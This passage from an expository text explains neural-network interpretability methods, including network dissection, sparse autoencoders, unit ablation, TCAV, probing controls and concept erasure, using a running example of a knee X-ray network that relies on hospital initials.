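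Some difference in the early layers is harmless, because a drawing of a cat can still show what matters with unusual colours and edges. But the mismatch extended into layers that respond to parts of objects. The experiment tested only one visualisation method and only units in the last layer, so it does not show that visualisations of middle layers fail equally badly. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses about a unit and other methods to test them.

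### Naming a unit by overlap

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the human judge with labelled images. They assembled a dataset called Broden, in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials and other concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit k, they found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. They enlarged the unit's activation map to the size of the image and marked the region Mₖ above the threshold. Then they compared this region with the labelled region L_c of every concept c, using intersection over union:

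IoU = Σ |Mₖ ∩ L_c| / Σ |Mₖ ∪ L_c|, where both sums run over the images

For example, in one small image the unit marks 6 squares and the dog covers 8, with 4 in common, so the union is 6 + 8 − 4 = 10. In a second image, the unit marks 2 squares of grass and none of the 6 that the dog covers, so the overlap is 0 and the union is 8. The IoU for "dog" across both images is (4 + 0) / (10 + 8), or about 0.22. The unit is named after its highest-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04.

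That cut-off is lenient. If dogs cover 0.5% of the dataset, the same share that the unit marks, a unit can pass with less than 8% of its marked area on dogs. But a unit can't score above 0.05 for a concept that covers 10% of the dataset, even if every position it marks lies on that concept. So a poor detector can get a low score, but so can a good one that marks only a small part of a large object. In a later network, a unit with an IoU of only 0.09 for aeroplanes (at a slightly looser threshold) distinguished ImageNet's aeroplanes from its other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%.

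Bau and colleagues asked people to check the names. In the last convolutional layer of the network AlexNet, people agreed on a description for 194 of the 256 units. They accepted 71% of the automatic names for these units, compared with 91% of the names other people had given. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic names, mainly because Broden had few suitable words for simple colours and textures. The method can't find a concept that is missing from its dataset. Someone would have to outline initials on X-rays before the method could name the unit in the knee network that responds to the hospital's initials, and they probably wouldn't do that unless they already suspected that the initials mattered.

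### One unit, several meanings

Some units have no good name because they respond to unrelated things. "Feature Visualization" shows a GoogLeNet unit that responds to the faces of cats and foxes and to car bodies. Researchers call such units polysemantic. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a layer represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction in the layer's activations instead of its own unit.

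Three features can share two units in this way. For example, cats could have the direction (0.87, 0.5), cars (−0.87, 0.5) and grass (0, −1), which are 120 degrees apart. The second unit's activation is 0.5 for both a cat and a car, so it doesn't distinguish them on its own, but the two units' activations together do. We can read a feature from the two units by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, adding the products and replacing a negative result with zero. If the image contains only a cat, this gives 1 for cats and 0 for cars and grass.

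The arrangement depends on features being rare. A cat and a car together produce the activations (0, 1), so each feature reads as 0.5 instead of 1. If grass is present as well, the activations add up to (0, 0) and all three features disappear. Layers with thousands of units have room for far more features, because almost any two random directions in them are nearly at right angles.

Even if features can point in any direction, single units are much more likely than random directions to match a nameable concept. Bau and colleagues tested this by randomly rotating the activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which replaced each unit with a mixture of all 256. The rotated layer contained the same information, but the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. This doesn't mean that single units are the best directions to study.

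### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A researcher can fit a direction to a concept chosen in advance, but a sparse autoencoder looks for directions without being given any concepts. It is a second network, trained on the activations x that many inputs produce in one layer of the first. Its encoder calculates how strongly each of m features is present, and its decoder adds up the features' directions d₁ to dₘ to rebuild the activations:

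z = max(0, W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ + b_dec

The number of features is usually many times the number of units in the layer. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second penalises the total strength of the features, so training favours using few of them. In the example, the activations for a cat are (0.87, 0.5). A dictionary that contained the two units could rebuild them perfectly with strengths of 0.87 and 0.5, at a penalty of 1.37λ. A dictionary with a direction for cats needs only a strength of 1, at a penalty of λ, so training leads towards that dictionary. (This assumes every direction has length 1. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer.) A newer design called TopK drops the penalty and allows only a fixed number of features to be active at once.

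*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was among the first papers to apply the method to language models, and others soon extended it to much larger ones. But a low loss doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found the directions the network uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. They trained four autoencoder designs and counted how many of the true directions each found.

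When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none (one found only 3 of the 3,200), yet they still reproduced about 67% of the variance in the activations. When some features were much rarer than others, as is likely in real networks, TopK recovered 43% and the rest 7–9%. Nearly all the features they recovered were the most common ones. If the same holds for real networks, an autoencoder could easily miss a shortcut that appears in only a few training examples.

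### Do the features come from the network?

In real networks the true features are unknown, so researchers often judge an autoencoder by whether its features make sense. In one common test, a language model describes each feature based on texts that activate it. A language model then reads other texts with some words marked and uses the description to judge whether the marked words activate the feature.

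*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to autoencoders fitted to the Pythia language models and to copies with random weights. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were near chance in a control where the same word received new random numbers each time it occurred. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones.

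This resembles the randomisation test for saliency maps and has a similar weakness, because a random network still responds to its input. Such a network gives a word such as "Tuesday" similar activations wherever the word appears, so an autoencoder can find a real, easily described "Tuesday" feature that the network never learned. Heap and colleagues found signs of this. In random networks most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in trained networks they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The score did not reflect this effect of training.

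Korznikov and colleagues took the opposite approach, keeping the language model (Gemma-2-2B) intact and preventing parts of the autoencoder from learning. They report that these autoencoders match fully trained ones on the standard tests. The match holds mainly for a version whose directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. This restriction is looser than it sounds, because such a direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to its starting point, while two random directions in this layer typically have a cosine of about 0.02. This version's encoder, which decides when each feature is active, was also free to learn.

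Results are more mixed for autoencoders with a completely frozen part. One design with frozen directions reproduced 58% of the variance, compared with 85% when fully trained. In a test of changing one fact about a city without changing others, frozen directions scored 0.57–0.62 and trained ones 0.72–0.74. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7 for interpretability, while fully trained features averaged 0.90. These results favour sparse autoencoders, since training clearly improved them.

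The test that picks the single best feature for recognising a concept, such as the sentiment of a text, was much less informative. Frozen directions did as well as trained ones, with an accuracy of 0.70, and a frozen encoder reached 0.65. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares sparse autoencoders with ordinary linear probes fitted directly to the activations, and Korznikov and colleagues cite it as evidence that sparse autoencoders generalise poorly across tasks. They say their own paper criticises the tests and does not pass judgement on the method.

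A second autoencoder may not find the same features as the first. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that an autoencoder's functional behaviour does not guarantee that its features are reproducible. If two autoencoders reconstruct the activations equally well from different features, we cannot conclude that either set is the one the network uses.

### Removing units

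Researchers can test whether a network uses a unit by switching it off. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, did this in a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They set the output of units in the last convolutional layer to zero, without retraining the network, and measured how accurately it could still tell ski resorts from other scenes. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on this task and 0.27% on choosing among all 365 kinds.

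| Units left on | Ski resort or not | All 365 kinds of scene |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four units most important for recognizing ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Other scenes followed the same pattern, and removing a scene's 20 most important units reduced accuracy for that scene to 53.0% on average. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on the training images and measured the drop in accuracy on new ones, so the drop isn't just an artifact of how they selected the units. They chose units by how much removing them reduced accuracy, and only afterwards checked which concepts those units matched. The experiment therefore shows that the network depends on a few units for each scene, but not that a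 unit labeled "snow" will matter more for ski resorts than an unlabeled one.

This seems to contradict an earlier finding by Morcos and colleagues, reported in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), that removing units selective for one class harmed overall accuracy no more than removing others. *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2019) likewise concludes that interpretable units are not critical to a network's performance on new data. The table suggests how both sets of results can be true. Removing 20 units nearly destroyed the network's ability to recognise ski resorts but lowered its overall accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, because ski resorts are one of 365 kinds of scene.

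To find out how a unit affected one prediction, a researcher has to switch it off for that image and compare the logits, because accuracy over many images doesn't show this. Suppose a unit in the knee network responds to printed letters, has an activation of 3 for this X-ray, and feeds directly into the logit for grade 4. If the connecting weight is 0.5, switching the unit off lowers the logit by 1.5. Switching it off leaves the logit unchanged if the weight is 0, even though the unit responds to letters just as reliably.

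A drop in the logit also doesn't prove that the unit's name explains the prediction. If someone had named the polysemantic GoogLeNet unit "cat" and switched it off for a photograph of a car, the score for "car" might fall, and they could wrongly conclude that the network uses cat features to recognise cars. To test whether the hospital's initials affect the prediction through the letter unit, a researcher could run the network twice with the initials covered, holding the unit at its original value of 3 in the second run. If the logit for grade 4 falls in the first run and recovers in the second, the initials raised the score through that unit.

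## How does one measure a prediction's sensitivity to a named concept?

A doctor who suspects that the knee network relies on printed initials can test this without finding a unit that responds to them. She can collect X-rays with initials, find the direction in which initials shift a layer's activations, and calculate whether a small step in that direction would raise the logit for grade 4. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, called this method testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. In their best-known example, they tested whether a network that recognises zebras is sensitive to stripes.

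### Training the probe

The researcher first collects images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a second set of random photographs. These images don't have to come from the network's training data, and Kim and colleagues used only 30 for some concepts. The researcher then runs both sets through the network and records one layer's activations for each image as a list of numbers, a.

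She then trains a linear probe to tell the two sets apart. The probe computes w · a + b and predicts "striped" if the result is positive. With logistic regression, a common way to train it, the result becomes a probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · a + b))), and training looks for the weights w and the constant b that

minimise −Σ log p (striped images) − Σ log(1 − p) (random images) + λ‖w‖²

The last term discourages large weights. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) note in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the original software instead defaults to the hinge loss, which ignores examples already on the correct side by a clear margin. With either loss, training changes only the probe's weights, not the network's.

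The activations for which w · a + b = 0 form the boundary between the probe's two predictions. In a layer with two units, the boundary is a straight line, and w is perpendicular to it and points towards the striped side. Scaled to a length of 1, w is the concept activation vector, or CAV. The researcher should check the probe's accuracy on images it wasn't trained on. If the accuracy is no better than guessing, w isn't a direction for stripes.

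A quicker method is to subtract the average activations of the random images from those of the striped images. If the averages are (1, 1) and (4, 5), the difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives a CAV of (0.6, 0.8). *FastCAV* (2025) instead subtracts the average of all the images, striped and random, which changes the difference's length but not its direction. It reports that the resulting explanations of GoogLeNet agreed with those from trained probes.

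But the two methods can disagree. Suppose that stripes add 1 to the first of two units, and that both units contain the same random noise. The difference of averages is (1, 0). A trained probe detects stripes best by subtracting the second unit from the first, which cancels the noise, so its direction is (0.71, −0.71). If the zebra logit is half the first unit plus the second, adding stripes raises it by 0.5, but a step of length 1 along the probe's direction lowers it by 0.35. Such reversals may be uncommon, since Wenkmann and Garreau found that different methods gave very similar CAVs.

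### From a direction to a score

For each zebra image x, the researcher computes the gradient of the zebra logit with respect to the layer's activations and multiplies it by the CAV, v:

S(x) = gradient · v

This is the directional derivative, the rate at which the logit changes as the activations move along the CAV. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which this derivative is positive. The table shows the calculation for four images, first with the CAV (0.6, 0.8) and then with a CAV that points in a slightly different direction.

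| Gradient | Derivative, CAV (0.6, 0.8) | Derivative, CAV (0.5, 0.87) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.93 |
| (−1, 1) | 0.2 | 0.37 |
| (0.2, −0.4) | −0.2 | −0.25 |
| (−0.5, 0.3) | −0.06 | 0.01 |
| **Mean** | 0.235 | 0.266 |
| **TCAV score** | 0.5 | 0.75 |

With the first CAV, two of the four derivatives are positive, so the score is 0.5, the value expected by chance. Yet the mean derivative is clearly positive. The score depends only on the signs of the derivatives, so the large effect on the first image counts no more than the small effect on the second.

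A high score can also be meaningless. Many networks compute each logit as a weighted sum of the last layer's activations. The gradient at that layer is then the same for every image, so all the derivatives have the same sign and the score is either 0 or 1. This is true of any CAV, including one trained to separate two sets of random photographs.

Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random images each time, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) instead compares a concept's scores with those of CAVs trained on random images alone. Passing such a test shows that a result is consistent, but the effect may still be small. For example, if 500 runs have an average score of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.1, then t = 0.02 / (0.1/√500) ≈ 4.5, which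 is highly significant even though the average is barely above 0.5.

In GoogLeNet, "dotted" scored high for zebras in one of the middle layers, but it failed the significance test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important for zebras. This agrees with common sense, but that agreement doesn't confirm what the network does.

In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues checked TCAV scores against an independent measure of what a network used. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions of the data with different shares of wrong captions. They then tested each network on photographs without captions. If its accuracy stayed high, it must have relied on the picture. All four networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, and the TCAV score for the picture was high in each. For cucumbers, both the accuracy without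 captions and the TCAV score for the picture rose as the captions became less reliable. The experiment is small, but the score reflected a difference in what the networks used.

### Why more examples may not steady the score

The second CAV in the table is the first one rotated by about seven degrees, as might happen if the researcher drew a different batch of random images. The last derivative rises from −0.06 to 0.01, which moves the score from 0.5 to 0.75, although the mean derivative hardly changes.

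Using more random images makes the CAV more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that its variance shrinks as 1/N, where N is the number of random images. Their experiments with images, text and tables showed the same decrease. But in most of these experiments the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as N grew, which they attribute to borderline images, whose derivatives are at or near zero.

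Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, describe the problem with a simple model. For one image, the measured derivative is a true value μ plus random error with variance σ²/N. The probability that it comes out positive is

P(S > 0) = Φ(√N μ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If μ is zero, the probability is ½ however large N is, so the image's vote remains a coin flip. If μ is a tenth of σ, the vote is positive 62% of the time with 10 random images, 84% with 100 and 99.9% with 1,000.

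Only images whose true derivative is exactly zero, then, stay unstable no matter how large N gets. But if μ is 0.03σ, the sign is still wrong about 30% of the time at N = 300, the largest number Wenkmann and Garreau tried, so some of the variance they saw might disappear with far more examples. Adding more zebra images doesn't solve the problem, because the same CAV determines the sign for every image, and many borderline signs can flip together.

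One remedy is to average the scores from several CAVs, as the original method does. The variance of the average falls as 1/s with s independent runs. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend dividing a fixed supply of random images among many runs to get a stable score, but using them all for one CAV to get a stable direction.

Schnoor and colleagues dispute the first recommendation. Smaller batches give noisier CAVs, which pull the average score towards 0.5. In the example with μ = 0.1σ, a single CAV trained with 1,000 random images votes "positive" 99.9% of the time, but ten CAVs trained with 100 each have an average vote of only 0.84. Schnoor and colleagues would use every image for a single CAV and replace the yes-or-no vote with a smooth one:

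α-TCAV score = average over x of Φ(κ S(x) / τ(x))

Here τ(x) is the standard error of the derivative for image x, and κ controls how sharply the vote changes near zero. If κ is 1, each vote is the probability that the true derivative is positive, assuming all values of μ were equally likely beforehand. Under their model, κ = 1/√(s − 1) gives the same expected score as averaging s runs, with no more variance. A very large κ gives the ordinary TCAV score.

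Suppose the two numbers in the example's CAV have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.1. The standard error of a derivative is then 0.1 times the length of the gradient. With κ = 1, the four votes are 1.00, 0.92, 0.00 and 0.15, which average 0.52. After the CAV turns, the average is 0.64, so the smooth score rises by 0.12, while the ordinary score rises by 0.25.

Schnoor and colleagues tested their method on photographs of birds. The ordinary score varied the most from one CAV to the next, while smoothing hardly changed the ranking of the concepts. But even a very stable score can describe the wrong direction, and smoothing can't correct that error. Some attributes are much more common in certain species, so a CAV trained on all the photographs together may partly represent species. When they built the CAV from comparisons within each species, some scores changed considerably.

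### What else the direction contains

The same thing could happen with the knee network. Most X-rays with the hospital's initials show severe arthritis, so a CAV trained to separate them from other X-rays would point partly towards severe arthritis. Any competent network would be sensitive to that direction, even one that ignored the initials. The doctor could avoid this by pasting the initials onto X-rays of every grade and training the CAV to separate these from the unaltered copies.

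Nicolson and colleagues call such mixing entanglement and demonstrate it with artificial images of coloured, textured shapes. The network had to recognise striped triangles. When any shape could be red, only "striped" and "triangle" had consistently high TCAV scores. When only triangles could be red, "red" scored high too. They consider this score misleading because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle. This shows that the network didn't need the colour, but might still have used it. If every red shape is a triangle, treating red as extra evidence for a triangle causes no errors. Recolouring a striped square red would have shown whether the network did this.

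A TCAV score also applies to only one layer. In the artificial images, the concept "cross" appeared to raise the score for solid red squares in one layer and lower it in the next, although the probes were more than 93% accurate in both. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, stripes appeared to matter for tigers and leopards in a late layer but not in earlier ones. Layers disagreed completely for only 2.1% of the concepts and classes tested on ImageNet and 5.5% of those tested on the artificial images. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers.

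The choice of negative examples also affects a probe's accuracy. Nicolson and colleagues trained probes on a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. With random images as negatives, the probes for medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the negatives were images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept. Probes for possible shortcuts, such as a ruler in the photograph, reached 80–90%, perhaps because a ruler is simpler to recognise.

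Someone could also tamper with the concept images. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2021) changed each pixel of the striped images by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, so that the images' activations resembled those of unrelated photographs. TCAV then no longer found stripes significant for zebras, though neither the network nor the zebra photographs had changed. Changes made for one network also worked on two others with different architectures. Similar changes to photographs of corgis made corgis appear important for recognising honeycombs.

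### Finding concepts automatically

TCAV tests only the concepts that someone thinks of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) proposed ACE, which looks for concepts in photographs of the class. ACE cuts each photograph into segments at three scales (15, 50 and 80 segments), enlarges each segment to the size of a full image, and records the network's activations for it. It then groups segments with similar activations, discards segments that fit poorly in their group, and ranks the groups by their TCAV scores.

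For basketball, the highest-ranked concept in Inception v3 was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 of the training photographs and found a jersey in 48. They also removed the five highest-ranked concepts from images across 100 classes, and the network misclassified more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly. The network recognised some classes from random collages of their top concepts, and it predicted basketball from a collage of jerseys alone. These results are better evidence that the network uses the concepts than the TCAV scores alone. However, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) warns that the baseline value used with the segments can bias the results, so ACE has the same difficulty with missing pixels as saliency maps.

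### Regions instead of directions

Some concepts do not correspond to a single direction in a layer's activations. Suppose a layer with two units has activations (1, 1) for tigers, (−1, −1) for zebras, (1, −1) for lions and (−1, 1) for cows. A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, but no straight line separates the striped animals, tigers and zebras, from the rest. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) therefore represents a concept as a region, or CAR. Roughly, an image belongs to the region if its activations are closer on average to those of the striped examples than to those of the others. The region can consist of separate pieces, one around the tigers and another around the zebras.

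Their TCAR score is the share of a class's images that fall inside the concept's region. On bird photographs, its correlation with the share of images that people had labelled as showing the concept was 0.86, compared with 0.52 for TCAV. On handwritten digits the figures were 1.00 and 0.60. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that TCAR describes the relation between classes and concepts more faithfully. But the TCAR score is computed without the logit, so the score for "yellow wings" would be the same even if the later layers made no use of wing colour. TCAR measures how often a concept is present in a class, while TCAV is meant to measure how the output responds to the concept, so TCAV's lower correlation doesn't show that it is wrong.

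### Building the concepts into the network

In a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, the first part of the network predicts a score for each concept on a fixed list, and the second part calculates the prediction from these scores alone. This removes the need to search for directions. For a knee, the first part might score narrowing of the joint and bony outgrowths, and the second part would calculate the grade from those two scores. A doctor could change one score and see how the grade changed. Crabbé and van der Schaar point out that developers must choose the concepts before training, which is difficult when nobody knows which ones matter.

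The concept scores may also carry information that their names don't suggest, a problem known as leakage. For example, the network might score outgrowths at 0.90 when they are present, and at 0.95 when the X-ray also has the hospital's initials. A doctor would read both numbers as "outgrowths present", but the second part of the network could learn to use the difference to predict grade 4. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove this signal, but the first part could still score outgrowths as present because of the initials. Nicolson and colleagues cite a related finding by Raman and colleagues, that some concept bottleneck models predicted concepts using parts of the image far from the relevant object.

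## Does a network use every concept that a probe can read from it?

A linear probe might detect the hospital's initials in a layer of the knee network with 95% accuracy even if the network does not use them. The probe may be detecting severe arthritis, which often accompanies the initials, or the later layers may not use the information that the probe detects.

### Probes that never saw their concept

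Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how well a probe can do without learning its concept. They used ResNet50 and 148 kinds of object outlined in the Broden images. For each kind, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it. They then collected 50 more images without horses, for example, that the "horse" probe wrongly labelled "horse", and trained a second probe to separate these from the original images without horses. None of the second probes' training images contained the object they were supposed to detect, yet these probes averaged 74% accuracy on new images, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

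The directions of the two probes had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms. Some of the similarity between the two probes arises because the first probe selected the second one's training images. The false alarms may also share real features with the object, as a cow has legs and a coat like a horse's.

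In a more direct test, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues gave the test images random new backgrounds, and the ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%. Pasted images are unusual, which could lower accuracy, but this probably doesn't explain most of the drop, because the accuracy of probes that had learned to match the object's outline fell only from 63% to 59%.

Probes easily pick up backgrounds because a layer has far more activations than the probe has training images. Many directions therefore separate the 100 images perfectly, and nothing in the training favours the horse over the pasture behind it. Testing the probe on ordinary photographs won't reveal the problem, because most horses in them are also standing in pastures.

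### What a probe can memorise

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they also trained probes on random tags. Each word had the same random tag wherever it appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

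| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more flexible probe was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real tags, and it could have learned almost any other set of tags too. Its high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

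*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a model's activations can't contain information about random tags. Its method scored 74.48% on these tags. Under that assumption, the score would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the number of bits needed to transmit the labels using the activations, so that anything a probe has to memorise increases the total.

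A control with random labels can show that a probe is memorising, but not that it detects pastures instead of horses. For that, the control labels must keep the misleading correlation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used such a control for probes on the language models LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes predicted whether transplanting an internal state from the model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognising only a state's position. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which left position as the only useful signal. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average AUC difference of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen. A doctor could run the same kind of control on the "initials" probe by shuffling its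 labels among X-rays of the same grade. If the real probe did no better than the control, it would be detecting only the grade.

### Dividing up a layer's variance

An ordinary probe tests one concept at a time, so its result can reflect anything correlated with that concept. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher et al., 2026) instead analyses all available concepts together with the outcome the network predicts. Its method, ICON, estimates how much of the variance in a layer's activations is explained by each concept and by the outcome.

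The first step uses partial least squares. It finds the weighted combination of concepts and the weighted combination of units that have the largest covariance. It then subtracts this pair from the data and looks for another, until a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance. In the second step, ICON takes each combination of units and ranks the concepts by the squares of their weights. It adds the concepts to a linear regression in that order, and each receives credit only for variance that the concepts above it don't explain. The results add up to one:

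Σₖ importance(cₖ) + unexplained share = 1

Suppose a layer has a single unit, whose activation has a correlation of 0.9 with melanoma. In the images used for the audit, melanoma has a correlation of 0.8 with a visible microscope lens, but the unit doesn't respond to the lens itself. The lens then has a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 with the unit, and on its own it appears to explain 0.72², or 52%, of the variance in the activation. ICON adds melanoma first, which explains 81%. The lens explains none of the rest, so it gets 0%, and 19% remains unexplained.

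Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on simulated images of coloured shapes. Of the 100 concepts, 85 had no effect on the images, so their true importance was zero. Some of the 85 were correlated with concepts that did have an effect. As this correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that a linear probe assigned to the irrelevant concepts was multiplied by 8 to 12, while the importance that ICON assigned was multiplied by 1.0 to 1.2. ICON also had a smaller overall error than seven other methods in the layers before the output. At the output, a standard regression measure did slightly better.

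They then trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions, none of which showed a microscope lens. For the audit, they pasted a lens onto 10% to 90% of the melanoma images, which raised the lens's correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. In the last two layers, the linear probe gave the lens up to 12% of the total importance, while ICON always gave it less than 1%. The probe was probably detecting melanoma rather than the lens. ICON did detect the lens when a network had learned to rely on it. As the proportion of melanoma training images with a lens increased from 0% to 90% across networks, the lens's share of the importance at the output rose from about 0% to 43%.

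In the early layers, a probe can fail in the other way, by detecting a concept that the network does not use. ICON found the lens in these layers both in the network trained without it and in one trained on images in which 40% of melanomas had it. The signal faded in the later layers of the first network but continued to the output in the second. An accurate probe on an early layer would detect the lens in both networks, although only the second had learned to use it.

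An object can affect a network's output even if it was absent from the training data. Rane and colleagues assume that a network can't rely on a lens that was absent, but it would have been better to compare the logits with and without the lens. Their stronger evidence comes from a network that predicted binge drinking from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy. According to ICON, the network's output depended mainly on the person's sex, while the probe also detected body mass index and other health measures. When Rane and colleagues trained the network again on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to guessing.

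ICON's way of dividing shared variance reduces false alarms, but it can hide a real shortcut. Suppose the unit's activation is 0.5 × melanoma + 0.4 × lens plus random noise, and every variable has a variance of 1. If the correlation between melanoma and lens is again 0.8, ICON assigns 67% of the variance to melanoma and only 6% to the lens, even though their weights are nearly equal. The networks that had learned to rely on the lens were an easier test, because the correlation in the audit images was only 0.30. The risk of missing a shortcut is another reason to audit the knee network with initials pasted onto X-rays of every grade.

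ICON also assumes that layers represent concepts linearly, and it can only assess the concepts it is given. A large unexplained share could mean that the list is missing a concept or that the layer represents a listed concept non-linearly. The simulation defined true importance as a share of the layer's variance, which ICON measures and a probe doesn't. Rane and colleagues, who were testing their own method, acknowledge that this difference in scale affects the comparison. They also note that ICON is observational and advise checking its results with targeted tests.

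### Erasing a concept

To test use directly, researchers erase the concept from the activations. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to a length of 1, the altered activations are

h′ = h − (h · w)w

With h = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), h · w is 2 and h′ is (0.8, −0.6). The probe's score no longer depends on the input, because h′ · w = 0.

A single probe rarely finds all the information about a concept, so in amnesic probing Elazar and colleagues train another probe on the altered activations, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common answer. They then run the rest of the network on the resulting activations. The table shows results for the last layer of BERT, a language model that recovered about 94% of words before the erasure.

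| Property erased | Probe's accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after erasure | Words correct after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Part of speech (12 kinds) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probe could identify the start of a phrase, but erasing this information did no harm. Erasing part-of-speech information did much more damage than removing the same number of random directions, so BERT evidently used that information here. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage done by erasure.

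The result for phrases is limited. It comes from a test in which BERT could see the words it had to predict, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the words, erasing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than removing random directions did.

### Three ways erasure can mislead

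Many studies remove only one direction. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this usually leaves the concept in place. Suppose two units contain the same value y, so h = (y, y), and the probe uses only the first. Setting the first unit to zero disables the probe, but a new probe can read y from the second. If the rest of the network uses only the second unit, the output doesn't change, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't need y.

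Jiang found this pattern in small sequence models on tasks such as tracking whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones and combining a series of permutations. Removing one direction reduced the models' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Removing directions until probes failed, or until the limit of 100, reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by no more than 3.9%. On the odd-or-even task, erasure also reduced the above-chance accuracy of fine-tuned versions of the language models Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M by 71% and 89%, although the erasure was seldom complete. Training a new probe after the erasure takes little compute and can reveal what remains, but a linear probe can't rule out non-linear traces.

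Erasing a concept can also remove too much. Erasing grammatical relations from a BERT layer removed 738 of its 768 dimensions. When Elazar and colleagues gave the relations back as labels and retrained the output layer, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the erasure must have removed other information too. Erasing the initials from the knee network could likewise remove information about severe arthritis. Comparison with random directions doesn't reveal this loss, because they rarely contain so much of that information.

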